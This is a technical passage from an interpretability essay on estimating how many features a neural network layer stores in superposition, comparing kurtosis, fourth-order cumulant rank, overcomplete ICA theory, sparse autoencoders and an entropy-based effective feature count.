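Having fifty times as many features raises the kurtosis by only 17%, whereas halving the activation rate of the five features raises it from 9.1 to 19.1. The formula can also be written as 1.5/(kp) − 4.5/k, so k has only a small effect once kp is fixed.

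If the spectrum is flat, the excess kurtosis averaged over all projections in d dimensions is 3d/(d + 2) × (1 − 3p)/(np). For a large layer with ten features active at a time, this is about 0.3, whether the layer stores 5,000 features or 5 million. An observer who knew p could calculate n from the kurtosis, but p is usually as uncertain as n. If the features also differ in strength, the rare and strong ones dominate the average.

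### The fourth-order cumulant matrix

A single projection uses only a small part of the fourth-order information. For activations with mean zero, the fourth-order cumulant of four units is

E[xᵢxⱼxₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxⱼ]E[xₖxₗ] − E[xᵢxₖ]E[xⱼxₗ] − E[xᵢxₗ]E[xⱼxₖ]

We can arrange these values in a d²-by-d² matrix K, with one row for each pair (i, j) and one column for each pair (k, l). If the features are independent and feature i has fourth cumulant κᵢ, then

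K = κ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + κ₂v₂v₂ᵀ + … + κₙvₙvₙᵀ

where vᵢ lists the d² entries of the outer product wᵢwᵢᵀ. This has the same form as the sum for C, with outer products in place of directions. A d-dimensional space has at most d linearly independent directions, but there can be d(d + 1)/2 linearly independent outer products, because a symmetric d-by-d matrix has that many free entries.

For independent features with nonzero fourth cumulants and directions in general position, the rank of K is therefore the smaller of n and d(d + 1)/2. *Fourth-Order Cumulant-Based Blind Identification of Underdetermined Mixtures* (De Lathauwer, Castaing and Cardoso, 2007) uses this rank to count signals that outnumber the sensors recording them. Gaussian features and ±a features active on exactly a third of inputs do not contribute to the rank, because their fourth cumulants are zero.

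In three dimensions, four features can point to the corners of a tetrahedron, and six can lie along the axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron. Both sets are tight frames, so both give flat spectra. The number of linearly independent outer products in each set equals the rank of its table of squared overlaps (wᵢ·wⱼ)². The squared overlap between two different features is 1/9 for the tetrahedron and 1/5 for the icosahedron. Neither table has a zero eigenvalue, so K has rank 4 for the tetrahedron and 6 for the icosahedron.

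The next table adds the ten axes of a dodecahedron. The activation rates give all three arrangements the same covariance matrix.

| Arrangement | Features | Activation rate | Eigenvalues of C | Nonzero eigenvalues of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 4.5% | three of 0.06a² | 0.052a⁴, three of 0.035a⁴ |
| Icosahedron | 6 | 3% | three of 0.06a² | 0.055a⁴, five of 0.022a⁴ |
| Dodecahedron | 10 | 1.8% | three of 0.06a² | 0.057a⁴, five of 0.023a⁴ |

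The rank of K distinguishes four features from six, but it is 6 for both six and ten features because that is the maximum in three dimensions. The matrices for the icosahedron and the dodecahedron are scalar multiples of each other. In a plane, the maximum rank is 3, so K has the same rank for the triangle and the pentagon.

For d = 4,096, the maximum is 4,096 × 4,097/2, or about 8.4 million. This would be high enough for many proposed feature counts, but the directions have to be in general position, and in Elhage and colleagues' toy models they often are not. A layer of 1,000 dimensions with 500 pentagons in perpendicular planes stores 2,500 features, but K has rank 1,500 because each plane adds at most 3 to the rank. With 1,000 opposite pairs instead, the layer stores 2,000 features and K has rank 1,000, because opposite directions have the same outer product.

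### What the full distribution determines

Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers independent sources from their linear mixtures, and is called overcomplete when there are more sources than dimensions. *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (Wang and Seigal, 2024) builds on an earlier theorem that has no upper limit on n. If no source is Gaussian and no two directions lie on the same line, the distribution of x determines how many directions there are, and determines each of them apart from order, sign and length. C determines much less, since it is compatible with any sufficiently large number of features.

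If some sources are Gaussian, the directions of the non-Gaussian ones are still unique. Two or more Gaussian sources can never be separated from each other. Wang and Seigal show that if exactly one source is Gaussian and the directions are in general position, the Gaussian source's direction is identifiable when n is at most d(d − 1)/2. It is not identifiable when n exceeds that number by more than one. The limit is again about 8.4 million for d = 4,096.

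Opposite pairs remain a problem even for methods that use the full distribution. When two nonnegative features point in opposite directions, ICA treats their difference as one source.

These theorems assume that the observer knows the distribution exactly. Xiao and colleagues show that they can be of little practical use when the observer has only samples. In their example, ten sources lie along evenly spaced lines in a plane, and the observer knows everything except how far the whole set has been rotated. Every projection has a kurtosis of 0.6, so the data are visibly non-Gaussian. Even so, estimating the rotation to within 4.5 degrees with at least 75% probability, whatever the true rotation, takes at least about 60 million samples. The number required grows exponentially with the number of sources, because with k lines all cumulants of order below 2k are the same at every rotation.

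Counting the sources would be far easier in this example. Each source has a kurtosis of 4, and 3 × 4/(2 × 10) = 0.6, so an observer who knew the kurtosis of each source could use the 0.6 to work out that there are ten. The sources in this example are active on every sample. If they were very sparse ±a features with no noise, a sample with one active feature would lie exactly on that feature's line, and a scatter plot would show the rotation almost immediately. The difficulty therefore depends on how much the features overlap in time as well as on their directions.

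### Cost, noise and dependence

For d = 4,096, K has about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ entries. Many are equal by symmetry, but storing each distinct value once in four bytes would still take about 47 terabytes. In *Overcomplete Independent Component Analysis via SDP*, Podosinnikova, Perry and colleagues (2019) could not run two earlier fourth-order methods even on 49-pixel image patches, because the methods needed too much time and memory.

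Their own method replaces K with generalised covariance matrices, which weight each activation x by exp(t·x) for some chosen vector t. If the features are independent, each matrix is a sum of the same outer products wᵢwᵢᵀ, with coefficients that depend on t, so enough choices of t give the same space of outer products as K. The method processed 6.76 million patches in about two hours on a laptop and returned 150 directions, but Podosinnikova and colleagues had to specify that number in advance, so the method did not count the features. Counting 100,000 features this way in a layer of 4,096 units would require more than 100,000 matrices, which would take up at least 3.4 terabytes.

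Gaussian noise raises every eigenvalue of C but leaves K unchanged, because its fourth cumulants are zero. With a limited sample, though, noise makes the estimates of K less accurate. Eigenvalues that should be zero become positive or negative, and an observer has to find a gap between them and those that are truly nonzero. *Blind Signal Separation in the Presence of Gaussian Noise* (2012) recommends unbiased estimates known as k-statistics, but these still vary from sample to sample. De Lathauwer and colleagues note that non-Gaussian noise changes K itself and has to be weak.

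Dependence between features is more serious. Suppose x is a Gaussian vector multiplied by a random overall scale, so that some activations are longer than others. It has no sparse features, yet every projection has positive kurtosis and K has the maximum rank. In three dimensions, we can choose the scale to match both C and K for the icosahedron exactly. The variance of the squared scale has to be about three times its squared mean. **A full-rank K is therefore no more proof of superposition than a flat spectrum is.**

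The sources may not need to be fully independent. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) proves that identifiability generally still holds if the mean of each source does not depend on the value of any other. Mutually exclusive features with values +a and −a satisfy this condition. But the result covers mixtures with as many sources as dimensions, so it does not extend to superposition.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds more than d directions

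Sparse autoencoders use sparsity directly instead of estimating cumulants. In the standard version, the encoder calculates

z = ReLU(Vx + b)

and the decoder rebuilds x as z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where d₁, d₂, … are the dictionary directions. Training reduces the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty λ Σ zᵢ. Without the penalty, an autoencoder could reconstruct every activation from d directions and their opposites, and would have no reason to learn more.

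The triangle shows how the penalty changes this. Suppose one feature is active at a time, with value +a or −a, so the activations lie at six points on a circle. A dictionary with one unit-length entry for each point has a penalty of λa per active input. A dictionary with two perpendicular axes and their opposites can also reconstruct all six points, but most points require two entries, and the average penalty is at least 24% higher. Training therefore favours six directions in a two-dimensional space. Each feature needs two entries here, one for each sign, because the ReLU allows only positive values.

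When several features are active together, the penalty can also favour directions that are not features. If two neighbouring features of the pentagon both equal +a, the penalty is 2λa when each uses its own entry, but only 1.62λa when a single entry halfway between them represents both. A dictionary with spare entries can therefore lower its loss by using them for common combinations of features.

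Hänni, Mendel and Kozaronek (2023), in *Decomposing Activations into Features*, describe an early test by Sharkey and colleagues on artificial data. The activations were sparse combinations of random directions, and an autoencoder recovered those directions closely if the experimenters chose the right dictionary size and penalty. They could check these choices against the true features in the artificial data but not in a real model, where the results were mixed. Hänni and colleagues point out that a researcher who assumes there are more than d features still does not know how many to look for.

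### What recovery guarantees require

Guarantees for sparse recovery usually assume a known dictionary and give conditions under which a decoder can find the active features. A classical bound from compressed sensing guarantees recovery if the number of active features is below (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest overlap between any two directions. In the earlier example of 50,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, with overlaps up to 0.23, the bound covers only two active features, yet the features remained readable with about ten active. The bound is conservative because it must hold for the worst combination of features, and most combinations cause much less interference.

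Shi and colleagues compare how many dimensions different decoders need to handle every combination of active features. A linear decoder needs a number that grows nearly quadratically with the number of active features, while sparse optimisation, which searches for the sparsest explanation of each activation, can work with linear growth, up to a logarithmic factor. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is only one linear map followed by a ReLU, so guarantees for sparse optimisation do not automatically apply to it.

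Learning the directions themselves is harder. Podosinnikova and colleagues prove that, for random directions in a high-dimensional space, their method can recover a direction with high probability when n is below about 2d ln d, or about 68,000 at d = 4,096. Their simulations suggest a limit nearer d²/4, or 4.2 million. Both figures assume that the method starts from the exact space spanned by the outer products, which would take unlimited data to determine. They also assume independent features and an additive model, and neither can be relied on for a language model.

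### An entropy-based count

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that gives less weight to rarely used dictionary entries. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer's activations, add up the absolute activations of each entry over many samples, and divide by the total for all entries. This gives each entry a share pᵢ. The number of "effective features" is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

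F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

This is the effective rank formula with shares of activation in place of singular values. Their measure of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons.

Bereska and colleagues describe F as the minimum number of neurons that could represent the features without interference. This is doubtful, because keeping n feature directions perpendicular takes n dimensions, however rarely some of the features are active. They mention a network that uses 1,000 interpretable features but has an F of only 50. If that network had 100 neurons, their measure would be 0.5, which they would interpret as no superposition, even though the network would store ten times as many features as it has dimensions.

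F is better understood as similar to the variance-weighted feature count, but with more weight on weak features. It still falls well below n when strengths vary. Suppose 100,000 features differ only in how often they are active, with rates proportional to 1/rank. The variance-weighted count is 89, as before, and F would be about 2,900 if the autoencoder recovered every feature perfectly.

To validate the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy models that compress 20 features into five neurons, with different levels of sparsity. They calculated F from each model's weights, then again from its activations alone, using a sparse autoencoder with 40 entries. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. This is good evidence that the autoencoder preserves the ranking of the models, but weaker evidence that the absolute values are right, since an estimate that was always double the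 true value would have the same correlation.

Another result suggests that the measure does not find superposition everywhere. Bereska and colleagues compressed small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, tasks in which the features are probably not sparse. F settled at about 12 features for reversal and 10 for sorting. When they compressed the models to fewer neurons than that, F fell with the number of neurons and performance collapsed.

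They also applied the measure to Pythia-70M, a small language model whose layers have 512 dimensions. In one MLP layer, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active. The paper gives two values of F for this layer, 5,600 and 10,000. Both are at least ten times the number of dimensions, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat F as a precise count.

### Does a nonlinearity defeat the rank argument?

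Bereska and colleagues considered using eigenvalues instead of entropy but rejected the idea. They argue that the covariance matrix of the autoencoder's entries has rank at most N, the number of neurons, because the entries are calculated from N numbers. A feature count based on eigenvalues could then never exceed N.

The argument is correct for the activations x, and for Vx + b before the ReLU. It fails after the ReLU, which the autoencoder in the same paper includes. For a counterexample, take three features along the triangle's directions, with at most one active at a time, each with probability p and value 1. The encoder takes the inner product of x with each feature direction. If the first feature is active, the results are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 0, so the outputs equal the original features. Their covariance matrix has eigenvalues p, p and p(1 − 3p), so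 its rank is 3 for any p below one third, although the layer has only two neurons.

The rank is still not a good feature count. Suppose a layer has one neuron with a Gaussian activation x, and the encoder calculates ReLU(x − b) for ten different thresholds b. No entry is a linear combination of the others, so their covariance matrix has rank 10, even though the layer has no sparse features. After a ReLU, the rank can be as high as the number of dictionary entries, so it depends on the dictionary that the researcher chose. Bereska and colleagues were right not to rely on these eigenvalues, but they give the wrong reason.

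### Dictionary size, feature splitting and training seeds

Every feature count from a fitted dictionary depends on how the researcher fits the dictionary. Larger dictionaries often replace one general entry with several specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a small dictionary's single entry for months might become twelve entries in a larger dictionary. If the twelve month directions share a component, both descriptions are reasonable, and they differ mainly in how much error they leave. Bereska and colleagues compare the problem to measuring a coastline, whose measured length increases as the ruler gets shorter.

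They tested this on small networks with 64 hidden neurons, trained to calculate the parity of groups of bits. The dictionaries ranged in size from half to 16 times the number of neurons. With a penalty λ of 0.1 or more, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a penalty of 0.01, it kept rising, and with a penalty of 10, the autoencoder suppressed most features.

The plateau partly answers the objection by showing that a larger dictionary does not have to produce a higher count. But its height depends on the penalty, and nothing in the activations determines the right penalty. The task was also simple, with only 15 input values. For attention outputs in Llama-3.1-8B, the number of live entries rose with every increase in dictionary size.

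Bereska and colleagues accept that absolute counts vary with the autoencoder and recommend comparing only networks analysed in the same way. This is reasonable for questions such as whether a training method increases or reduces superposition. The comparison can still mislead if the autoencoder fits one network better than the other, and it does not show how many features a layer has.

The random start of training also affects which entries a dictionary learns, as Delisle and Tan's poorly matched dictionaries show. This does not by itself refute a count, since the total could stay the same even if individual entries changed, but it makes it harder to claim that each entry corresponds to one feature of the network. Good scores on standard evaluations do not establish that correspondence. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random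 starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations. They also note that an autoencoder can score well while splitting one feature into several entries.

Researchers have suggested stricter tests. Bereska and colleagues propose training nested dictionaries of several sizes and counting only features that separate from one another across those sizes. Dictionary entries that always occur together would count as one feature. Hänni and colleagues suggest retraining only the weights into and out of a layer, with the rest of the network fixed, and checking whether a method finds the same directions again.

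Splitting would not be ambiguous in the ideal ICA model, which requires features to be independent. The twelve month features exclude one another, so they are dependent and could not count as twelve separate sources. But features in real text are often dependent, as the word statistics of Prieto and colleagues show, so requiring independence would rule out many of the features that researchers want to count.
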